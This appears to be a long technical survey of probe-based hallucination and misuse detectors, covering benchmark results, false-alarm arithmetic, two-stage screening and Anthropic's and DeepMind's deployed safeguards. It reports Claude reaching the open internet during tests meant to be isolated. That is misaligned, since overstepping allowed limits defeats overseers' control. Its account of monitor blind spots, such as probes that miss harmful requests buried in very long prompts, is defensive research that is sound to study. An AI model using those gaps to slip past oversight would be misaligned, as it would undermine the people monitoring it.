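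A model's false answers can be more consistent than its true ones. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested a detector based on how much a model's activations vary across ten sampled answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the detector's AUROC was 0.27, far worse than guessing. They explain that the model was confident about the myths, so its false answers varied less. Reversing the score would give 0.73, but an operator would have to know in advance that the traffic consisted of such questions.

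A probe trained on truth labels has a better chance of detecting consistent errors than a method that measures how much a model's answers vary, because the probe is trained to predict correctness. It can succeed only if the activations for false statements differ from those for true ones. They may differ even when the model assigns high probability to both, and this is the main argument for looking beyond the output.

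### A probe for invented names and dates

The most detailed test of this idea on long answers is the September 2025 probe of Obeso and colleagues. They built it in four steps:

1. They gave models thousands of prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and biography, and asked for as many specific details as possible. The resulting answers were full of names, dates and citations, many of them wrong.
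2. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out each of these items and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as fabricated. Software discarded any item that did not match the answer word for word, since the labelling model occasionally invented passages.
3. Each token inside an item took that item's label.
4. The probe learned to predict the label from the activation at each token.

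After training, the probe needs no search. It scores every token as the model writes it.

The third step causes a problem because a label can cover more tokens than the error does. Suppose a model writes "2002" as two tokens, "20" and "02", and the right year is 2005. Only the second token is wrong, but both carry the label "fabricated". The standard training loss for a token labeled "fabricated" with score p is −ln p. If the probe scores "20" at 0.1 and "02" at 0.8, the losses are 2.30 and 0.22, and training will mainly raise the score of "20", the correct token.

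To avoid this, the researchers added a second loss that uses only the highest score within each item, which here is 0.22. For a supported item the highest score has to be low, so every token in it has to score low. The total is

loss = (1 − ω) × (loss over all tokens) + ω × (loss over the highest-scoring token of each item)

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. The first part guides the probe steadily early on, and the second then trains it to focus on the tokens that matter.

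The group tested two kinds of probe. The linear probe leaves the model untouched. The other adds LoRA adapters, small trainable adjustments to the model's layers, which make the activations easier to classify. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with AUROC first and then recall at a 10% false positive rate:

| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
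| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71, 30% | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65, 24% | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84, 55% | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| MATH (worked problems) | 0.69, 32% | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The probe's training data did not include the medical and mathematical sets, so the probe generalized beyond the data it was trained on. Asking the model itself whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked poorly on long answers, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, and training the model for that task barely helped.

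A 10% false positive rate is still high for text with so many specific facts, since an answer with 30 correct names and dates would get about three false flags. The labels also limit what readers can conclude from small differences, because a human checker agreed with only 84% of the labels in a sample of 50.

The adapters that make the LoRA probe more accurate can also change what the model writes. Without any constraint, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B won only 36% of comparisons with the original, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 71% to 63%. A penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities removed the damage and reduced the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890. Operators who use adapters still have to retest the whole model, which is unnecessary with a linear probe.

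In *Simple factuality probes detect hallucinations in long-form natural language generation* (2025), Han, Band and colleagues also built lightweight probes for long answers and compared their accuracy and computing requirements with those of repeated sampling. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, built probes to detect text that departs from a source the model was given, such as a document to summarise. These probes worked reliably on the task they were trained for, reaching 95% of their best performance as early as the fourth layer, but transferred poorly to other tasks.

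Obeso and colleagues also tried acting on the flags. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they stopped the model as soon as any token scored above 0.5 and replaced the answer with "I don't know" or similar words. Llama-3.3-70B then answered 19% of the questions, down from 76%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 28% to 50%. Those rates imply the following counts for 1,000 questions:

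| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones, and half of the remaining answers were still wrong. Qwen-2.5-7B was right on under 6% of the questions it attempted, and with the same method, 89% of its remaining answers were wrong. The researchers concluded that losing about half of the correct answers makes the approach impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness.

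### How much hidden states add

Most of these comparisons test a probe against one simple alternative at a time. An operator usually has more information, including the prompt, the text of the answer and the token probabilities. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked how much hidden states improve on all of these combined.

The questions were about cybersecurity, where answers can be checked against fixed catalogues and reference answers. One task was multiple choice. In the other, which was open-ended, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and wrote its catalogue code. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that does not exist.

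For each task they trained five classifiers on different kinds of evidence:

- the answer itself, meaning the code or the chosen letter
- its length and format
- its full text
- the token probabilities, the agreement among repeated samples and, in the open-ended task, the model's stated confidence
- the prompt

A further classifier combined the five scores into a baseline. The researchers then added a sixth score, from a probe on hidden states, and measured the change in AUROC. The table gives their best hidden-state method for Qwen on the open-ended task and their fullest text baseline for multiple choice:

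| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
| Open-ended, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Adding a probe to evidence from the output improves detection slightly. Much of what the probe extracts from hidden states is also available from the output, so a high AUROC for the probe alone overstates what it would add to a service that already uses that evidence. Obeso and colleagues' probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when a different model had written the text, which supports this reading.

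The open-ended gain of 0.004 deserves less weight than the multiple-choice gain because the baseline, a classifier that saw only the codes Qwen had written, already scored 0.983, which left almost no room for improvement. The same codes could appear in both training and test data, so the classifier could largely memorise which ones were fake. A model inventing names for live users would produce mostly new ones, and Li, Ma and Wang say their data cannot show how the detectors would perform on codes they had not seen. For Llama, the two gains are similar as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1. Hidden states closed 14% of that gap on the open-ended task and 17% on multiple choice.

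On multiple choice, a probe on hidden states alone also did slightly better than the baseline, which combined five kinds of output evidence. An operator with no existing detector could therefore use the single probe instead. Both models were small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the same figures hold for the largest models.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some of the detectors' reported success comes from the test data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detectors on six data sets, using Llama-3.3-70B for the full comparison and eleven other models for part of it. In four of the data sets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one. A detector can then score well by picking up differences in phrasing, even if the activations contain no sign of error.

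DRIFT, a probe that uses the changes in activations between layers, reached an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, a widely used data set. Its score fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions. A control from the same study, which compares only the texts of the answers and doesn't use the model, scored 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.89 on a legal data set.

The other two data sets do not put the answers in the prompt. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, the supervised probes DRIFT and SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reached 0.91 with the 70B model and averaged 0.88 over all twelve models. Most methods that need no labels did much worse. On RAGTruth, where a model answers from retrieved documents, both probes were no better than guessing.

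Hussain and Kantarcioglu report these last two results inconsistently. In their main results, the text-only control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so differences in wording could explain part of the probes' 0.91, but elsewhere they describe the control as near chance on that dataset. On RAGTruth, they write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results also list one at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

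*OpenHalDet* reports much better detection on RAGTruth, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78 for SAPLMA across four models. In that benchmark each model wrote its own answers, which GPT-4o-mini labelled. In *PARALLAX* the models seem to have shared one set of labelled answers, so they were probably reading other models' text. That would weaken any signal specific to the model that made the error. It could also explain why token probabilities were almost useless in *PARALLAX*, with AUROCs near 0.5, but moderately useful elsewhere.

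The average results on question answering in *OpenHalDet* show that access to hidden states is not enough by itself:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA (hidden states, trained on labels) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| CCS (hidden states, no labels) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

CCS looks for a direction in the activations that behaves consistently when a statement is affirmed and denied, without using labels. It has the same access to activations as SAPLMA but does worse than perplexity on every model, so part of SAPLMA's lead comes from its labels. In the benchmark, SAPLMA was trained on 60% of each data set and tested on a held-out part of the same set, an advantage that perplexity lacks.

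The artefact in HaluEval does not affect the entity probe, because Obeso and colleagues labelled answers that the models had written freely. The probe could still rely on other shortcuts. For example, if models invent journal citations more often than city names, a probe can score well just by recognising citations. Training a text-only classifier on the same labels would show how much of the probe's 0.87 score comes from such patterns.

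### The case from cost and speed

Even if hidden states add little to a strong baseline, a probe may still be preferable because it needs less computation. Li, Ma and Wang's baseline includes agreement among repeated samples, so a service using it would have to generate several answers to every question. When they removed the probability and sampling evidence, hidden states improved detection more, although overall detection got worse. A probe can therefore supply some of the information that repeated sampling provides.

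Measurements of computation mostly support this argument. In *OpenHalDet*, the methods that generate several answers consistently used the most computation, which often helped little on question answering but helped more on reasoning and code. *HalluScan* estimated that sending 40% of queries to a text comparison that takes little computation, and using semantic entropy for the rest, would reduce average computation by a factor of about 1.7 and lower the AUROC from 0.688 to about 0.634.

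Some probes are slow, however. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured 111 milliseconds for SAPLMA and 1.2 seconds for DRIFT, which processes a vector of 49,164 numbers, in addition to about 10 milliseconds to extract the hidden states. A classifier on token probabilities took 2 milliseconds. Although DRIFT took about a second longer than SAPLMA, it was no more accurate on most of the models.

Speed matters most when the detector has to stop a reply partway through. A probe can stop it at the first invented citation, whereas semantic entropy requires samples to be generated first and a search requires a complete claim. This advantage disappears when nobody needs the reply immediately, as with a report that somebody will read the next day.

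Most of the work in building a probe is producing the labels. Obeso and colleagues trained the LoRA version for Llama-3.1-8B in less than two hours on one H100, a standard data-centre chip. They published their labels and found that, for one model, labels made for a different model worked almost as well as its own.

### Detectors on live answers

All of the detection results above come from fixed data sets. The record of working systems is much thinner:

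| System | What it reads | Where it runs | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's confidence checks | Token and no-speech probabilities, and repetition in the text | On by default in OpenAI's software | Offline tests by outsiders |
| Log-probabilities from OpenAI and Google | Token probabilities | Offered to customers, who build their own checks | Worked examples for developers |
| Entity probe | Activations | Research code | Offline tests; its developers consider it unready for production |
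| Nabla's check on medical notes | The note, the transcript and the patient's details | A live clinical service | The company's description |
| HaluGate | The question, the tool results and the answer | Open-source software for operators | Speed, and accuracy for parts of the system |

None of these has a published recall or precision for false statements in live chatbot answers. Whisper's checks are the clearest case of internal signals in everyday use, but they apply to transcripts. Google uses probes in production, but to detect misuse. Other companies may well run probability checks or hallucination probes without saying so, since token probabilities are easy to log and a company has little reason to advertise how often its model is wrong.

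HaluGate is designed for production and reads no internal signals. Its developers, who also work on the serving engine vLLM, describe it in vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*. It handles cases where the model has called a tool, such as a database, and the answer can be checked against the tool's reply. In their example, the tool returns that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the model's answer gives 1950 and 500 metres.

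HaluGate checks answers with three small models. The first determines whether a request calls for facts, so that requests for poems and programming questions skip the other two. The second takes the tool's reply, the question and the answer, and marks each token of the answer that the reply does not support. The third compares each marked passage with the reply and classifies the two as conflicting, agreeing or unrelated. If they agree, HaluGate drops the flag. The operator chooses whether to block a flagged answer, attach a warning or only log it.

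vLLM reports that the whole check typically takes 76 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and 162 milliseconds in slow cases. The marking step takes longer when the source material is longer, about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens and 365 for 16,000, so the check is likely to take more than 76 milliseconds in a service that feeds long documents to its model. Those times are still short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that vLLM says a model typically takes to write an answer.

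Accuracy is the system's weaker side, with an F1 score of 59% for the marking step. This step misses nearly half of the unsupported passages, and a third of its flags are wrong. The final comparison can remove false flags but cannot recover passages that the marking step missed, so the complete system must also miss nearly half. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the three models together.

HaluGate also cannot check statements the model makes from memory. When no tool has supplied a source for a factual question, HaluGate labels the answer "unverified" and passes it on. An internal-signal detector could still score that answer.

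## False alarms and two-stage screening

A detector that does well in testing can still raise mostly false flags in production. Test sets usually contain plenty of failures, because researchers need examples, but live traffic may contain very few. When failures are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

Operators can reduce false alarms by putting a slower, more accurate check behind the detector. Anthropic has published unusually detailed deployment figures for such a system. The system screens for misuse, so its figures show directly how a probe behaves on live traffic but are only indirect evidence about detecting hallucination.

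### Precision when failures are rare

Precision depends on the base rate π, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N answers, πN are failures, and the detector catches a share r of them, which gives πrN true flags. The other (1 − π)N answers are fine, and the detector wrongly flags a share f of them, which gives (1 − π)fN false flags. Dividing the true flags by all flags cancels N:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

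Suppose a service produces a million answers, 1% of them false, and its detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector would flag 8,000 of the 10,000 false answers, along with 49,500 of the 990,000 correct ones. Its precision would be 8,000 out of 57,500, or 14%, so a reviewer would have to check about seven flagged answers to find one error.

Now suppose the failure is a type of misuse that occurs once in 10,000 requests, and the detector's false positive rate is ten times lower, at 0.5%. A million requests contain 100 harmful ones, and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so its precision is under 2%.

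With recall fixed at 80%, precision varies as follows:

| Base rate | False positive rate 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 95% | 99% |
| 1% | 14% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 14% |

The ratio of true flags to false ones is πr / ((1 − π)f), where π is the fraction of requests that are harmful, r is recall, and f is the false positive rate. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth increases this ratio tenfold, while raising recall from 80% to 100% increases it by only a quarter. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a detector with 80% recall can wrongly flag at most about one in 12,500 harmless requests for half its flags to be correct.

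False alarms are less of a problem for hallucination than for misuse, because hallucination is more common. Even so, with the entity probe's recall of 70% and false positive rate of 10%, precision would fall from 44% to 7% if the share of details that are fabricated dropped from one in ten to one in a hundred. A detector's flags therefore become less reliable as the model it monitors gets more accurate, even if the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

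Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. If a detector flags none of n harmless examples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless examples with no flags, which is more than many test sets contain.

### Checking every token

A detector that scores every token can make a mistake at every token. If a harmless token triggers a flag with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a reply of n tokens is

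1 − (1 − p)^n

If a detector has a 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging each token, and these errors are independent, a 1,000-token reply has a 9.5% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. For a 10,000-token reply, the chance is 63%. Keeping it at 0.1% for a 1,000-token reply would require a per-token false alarm rate of about one in a million.

In practice the errors are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. One confusing passage tends to produce a run of high scores, so the false flags fall in fewer replies than the formula predicts. The per-token rate alone is not enough to calculate the difference, so it is safer to measure false alarms over whole conversations. Cunningham and colleagues did this for many of their tests, setting thresholds that flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

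Averaging raw scores (the values before the sigmoid) over 16 tokens when training their probe also reduces false alarms. Suppose 15 tokens have a raw score of −4 and one has a raw score of 6. On its own, the high-scoring token would get a harm score of 0.998, but the average of all 16 is −3.4, which gives a harm score of 0.03. If all 16 tokens had a raw score of 1.5, the harm score would be 0.82. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

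In live use, the probe keeps a running average of its scores that gives recent tokens more weight. It stores only one number between tokens, whereas a sliding window would need to store the last 16 scores.

The training labels can cause false alarms too. Each training conversation has a single label, but the probe has to produce scores throughout the conversation, before anyone knows how it will end. If two conversations have the same innocent opening and only one later turns harmful, standard training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the whole opening, because half of the conversations that start this way are labelled "harmful".

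Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position in the conversation a different weight in the training loss:

weight at position t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the averaged raw score at position t, and the sum runs over all positions s. If three positions score −4, −4 and 2, their weights are 0.25%, 0.25% and 99.5%. In a harmful conversation, the first two positions then hardly affect the loss, so the probe can keep scoring them as harmless. In a harmless conversation, almost all of the loss comes from the third position, where the probe wrongly gave a high score. The loss there is 2.13, compared with 0.13 for the same score in a harmful conversation. A heavy penalty suits a detector that stops a reply at the first flag, since one wrong high score is enough to cut off a harmless exchange.

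### How two-stage screening works

In two-stage screening, a detector that uses little computation checks everything and escalates suspicious cases to a second detector that uses more. If the second detector clears a false alarm, the error takes some computing time but doesn't disturb the user. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for the first detector and catch more real failures. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the process to escalating a request to a manager.

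In a hypothetical example, a system receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. A probe catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly escalates 5% of the harmless ones. A second model then flags 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Escalated by the probe | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
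| Flagged by the second model | 86 | 500 | 15% |

The full system has a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The two models' false positive rates multiply, so neither model has to reach 0.05% alone.

Real systems are likely to do somewhat worse than this multiplication implies. The harmless requests that reach the second model already looked suspicious to the probe, so the second model will probably misjudge a larger share of them than it would in a random sample. The whole system's recall also can't exceed the probe's, since the second model never sees what the probe missed.

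The average compute per request is the compute used by the screening check plus the escalated share times the compute used by the second check. An early version of Anthropic's system used a language model for each check. The screening model used about a third as much compute as the larger second model and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the larger model uses 1 unit per request, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and screening accounts for 77% of it. Screening with a probe instead takes almost no compute. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

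Google DeepMind and OpenAI use similar designs. Google DeepMind also pairs probes with a language model. OpenAI's biology safeguard starts with a fast classifier that only identifies whether the text is about biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Identifying a topic is easier than detecting misuse, but this filter presumably sends a lot of ordinary biology to the second, more compute-intensive check.

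Two-stage screening can also work when the target is extremely rare, provided the results aren't needed quickly. After Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be isolated, Anthropic searched its records for further cases. A scan for signs such as public web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, so only about one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts contained an incident that serious. Finding all four known cases is reassuring about recall, but four is a small sample. The initial scan read only text, so this supports two-stage screening in general, not the use of internal signals.

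The same approach could reduce the searches needed to check facts, with a probe choosing which statements to look up. Based on the entity probe's figures, if one detail in ten were wrong, such a system would search for 16% of the details and miss 30% of the errors. Lowering the threshold would catch more errors but require more searches. Nobody appears to have published live-traffic results for such a system. A further check may also do little more than withhold doubtful output. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* tested six checking methods and found that voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records without recovering the right answers.

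### Anthropic's probe on live traffic

Anthropic designed its system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The classifier reads the user's request and Claude's reply together, because a reply may look harmless on its own.

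The final decision uses both raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a raw score of 1.5, which is mildly suspicious. If the classifier's score is −3, the combined score is −0.53, or 0.37 after the sigmoid. If the classifier's score is 2, the combined score is 1.73, or 0.85 after the sigmoid. A low classifier score can offset a mildly suspicious probe score, but a probe score of 5 would outweigh the classifier's −3 and give a final result of 0.80.

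The system still uses the probe's score alongside the classifier's because the two make different mistakes. In offline tests, the probe's scores matched a text-reading classifier's less closely than two such classifiers' scores matched each other. The probe and the small classifier together also caught more harmful exchanges than either did alone.

In the shadow deployment of December 2025, the system produced these rates:

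| Step | Share of traffic | Per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by the probe | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| Escalated to the classifier | 5.5% | 55,000 |
| Flagged by the whole system | 0.05% | 500 |

The combined score cleared about 99% of the exchanges that the probe escalated. The operator would have interrupted 110 times as many exchanges if it had acted on the probe's decisions alone, at the same threshold.

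Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three others they built. The last column shows how many serious weaknesses paid testers found per million test queries, a rough indication of how much each system missed.

| System | Flags per million exchanges | Relative computing cost | Weaknesses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 730 | 100 | 18.7 |
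| One classifier reading both | 380 | 150 | 8.9 |
| Two language models in sequence | 360 | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 500 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the first published version of the system to 0.05% in this one, a drop Anthropic emphasises in its announcement. The probe does not explain most of that drop, because Anthropic's rebuild of the older design, with separate classifiers, already had a rate of 0.073%. The system with two language models also had a lower rate than the one with the probe.

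The probe clearly reduced the computing needed for screening. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the first version added 23.7%. The probe may also have made the system harder to defeat, but the last column is based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 weaknesses, and numbers that small could easily differ by chance.

### What a flag rate leaves out

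A flag rate includes both correct and false flags, so the same rate can correspond to very different levels of precision. Suppose the system caught 80% of harmful exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, 80 of the 500 flags per million exchanges would be correct, a precision of 16%. If one in 100,000 were harmful, only 8 would be correct, a precision of under 2%.

The flag rate puts an upper bound on the false positive rate, because even if every flag were wrong, the system would be flagging only about 0.05% of harmless exchanges. Anthropic's announcement describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are nearly equal if harmful requests are very rare, which seems likely for weapons of mass destruction. The flag rate sets no similar bound on recall, since a detector that flagged nothing would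 have the lowest possible flag rate and catch no harmful requests.

A low average false-flag rate can also hide a high rate for a particular group of users. In the offline tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and the text-reading classifiers to the same 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. They do not report how many more. Suppose chemistry and biology requests made up 2% of traffic and received all the false flags. An overall false-flag rate of 0.05% would then mean a false flag on one in 40 of those requests, and a working chemist might get one every day.

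Results on WildChat did not predict the live rates closely either. Anthropic set both the rebuilt older design and the single classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On live traffic, the older design flagged 0.073% and the single classifier flagged 0.038%.

### Blocked work on later models

Anthropic used the two-stage design again for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. SC Media reported that the cybersecurity safeguard first screens the model's activations, and a classifier then makes the final decision. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the classifiers also covered biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. The company tuned the safeguards cautiously and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Flagged requests usually went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused.

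This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which counted exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a session of 100 exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. The new safeguards also covered far more subjects, which probably explains much of the difference.

Press reports have confused flag rates with false positive rates. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief described the 5% flag rate as a false positive rate, although it included correct flags. The practitioner also reported that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more than 5% of the time. This is consistent with a 5% flag rate overall, because security workers send far more prompts that resemble attacks than the average user does.

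Outside testers found the same concentration. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected results from several groups. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the share was about 35%. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

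One small anonymous test came closer to measuring a false positive rate, because it used only ordinary exam questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that the safeguards blocked 43 of 120 questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The test used only 15 questions per subject and covered a single point in time. Zero flags out of 45 is compatible with a true rate as high as 6%, so the test can detect severe overblocking but can't measure a rate near 0.05%.

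The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when blocked questions counted as failures. A capable substitute model makes false alarms much less harmful, which allows a lower threshold. Customers using Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had turned on the substitute.

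A false alarm can interrupt a long task partway through. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped before finishing. Agents also give a detector more text to misjudge. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks on Claude Opus 5, a later model, cover files, memory, search results and connected tools, and any of these can trigger a switch to the older model.

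### Revised thresholds

Anthropic changed the Fable safeguards several times in their first three months:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with broad safeguards | They trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | More false flags on routine coding and debugging |
| August 7 | Rewritten biology rules and a retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to the older model |
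| September 1 | Fable 5.1 launches with updated safeguards | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |

The June change was meant to block a behaviour that the earlier classifier had allowed, but it also added false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately flags a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

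At launch, that margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. To narrow the margin, the company rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, spelled out harmless uses in detail, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed harmful requests, whereas raising a threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests.

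Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally triggered on harmful and sensitive research requests, but it published no recall figure. The 85% drop is therefore good evidence that users see fewer interruptions, but weaker evidence that the classifier is more accurate. Its relevance to probes is also uncertain, because Anthropic does not say whether the biology safeguard uses one.

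The evidence for the cybersecurity safeguard is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 confirms that a probe screens all traffic and that its score counts in the final decision. To measure false alarms, the company sampled cybersecurity traffic from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Every session in the sample was supposed to be harmless, so each block was a false positive unless the session was mislabelled. On a separate set of harmful examples, the safeguards caught essentially everything. Precision on live traffic remains unknown because it also depends on how common harmful requests are.

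Even the definition of "false positive" varies. The system card applies the term only to uses the classifier is not meant to block, which would leave out harmless requests blocked on purpose. The biology announcement does count requests in the safety margin. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported the 60% improvement as a reduction in false positives, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described it as a reduction in interventions, a count that would include correct ones.

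Customers can respond to false alarms by leaving. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Complaints are one of the few ways an operator learns about mistakes, but users can complain only about interventions they can see. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards against using it to develop advanced language models, but later apologised and made them visible (Fortune, 2026).

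Flag rates also leave out traffic that a detector never checks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

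## When live inputs differ from the training data

A detector learns from one set of examples and then runs on whatever users send. Researchers call a difference between the two a distribution shift. Live prompts may be much longer than the training examples, mix languages, or use an alarming word in a harmless way. Such a shift can sharply change a detector's error rates, even if the detector and the model stay the same.

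Even a small shift in inputs can make a detector much less accurate. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems, MATH, had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another, GSM8K, although the model had not changed.

Differences in the serving software seem to matter less. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one configuration and ran each under others with different batch sizes and numerical precision. The probes still ranked examples in much the same order. The accuracy figures understated how many individual verdicts changed, by a factor of two to nine, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If ten correct verdicts become wrong and six wrong ones become correct, the number of correct verdicts falls by only four, although 16 have changed.

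### Long prompts

The best-documented failure comes from Google DeepMind's work on cyber misuse, published in January 2026. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google put into Gemini. The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so a programmer can paste in whole code repositories. To imitate such prompts, the group placed harmful requests before, after or between repositories. It built harmless prompts in a similar way, averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

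A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a 100,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of ten tokens. The probe gives each of those tokens a raw score of +5 and each of the other 99,990 a score of −1. The mean is

(10 × 5 − 99,990 × 1) / 100,000 = −0.9994

A completely harmless prompt would score −1, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart. With a threshold of 0, the harmful prompt is not flagged. In a 50-token prompt, the same request would have had a mean score of +0.2 and been flagged. The probe scored the harmful tokens correctly in both cases, but averaging diluted their scores in the longer prompt.

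An attention probe learns a second score, a, for each token and weights the token by exp(a), so tokens that seem important count more. If the ten harmful tokens have a = 5 and all others have a = 0, each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as an ordinary one. In a 1,000-token prompt, this raises the weighted average to +2.6. In a 100,000-token prompt, the ordinary tokens still outweigh the harmful ones, and the average is −0.91. The standard attention probe missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones.

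Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, because extra harmless tokens cannot lower a maximum. But any of them can raise it and cause a false alarm, and these prompts contain hundreds of thousands of them. One variant, which adds up the highest scores from 20 separately learned scoring rules, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Other variants based on a maximum flagged between 2% and 44% of those prompts.

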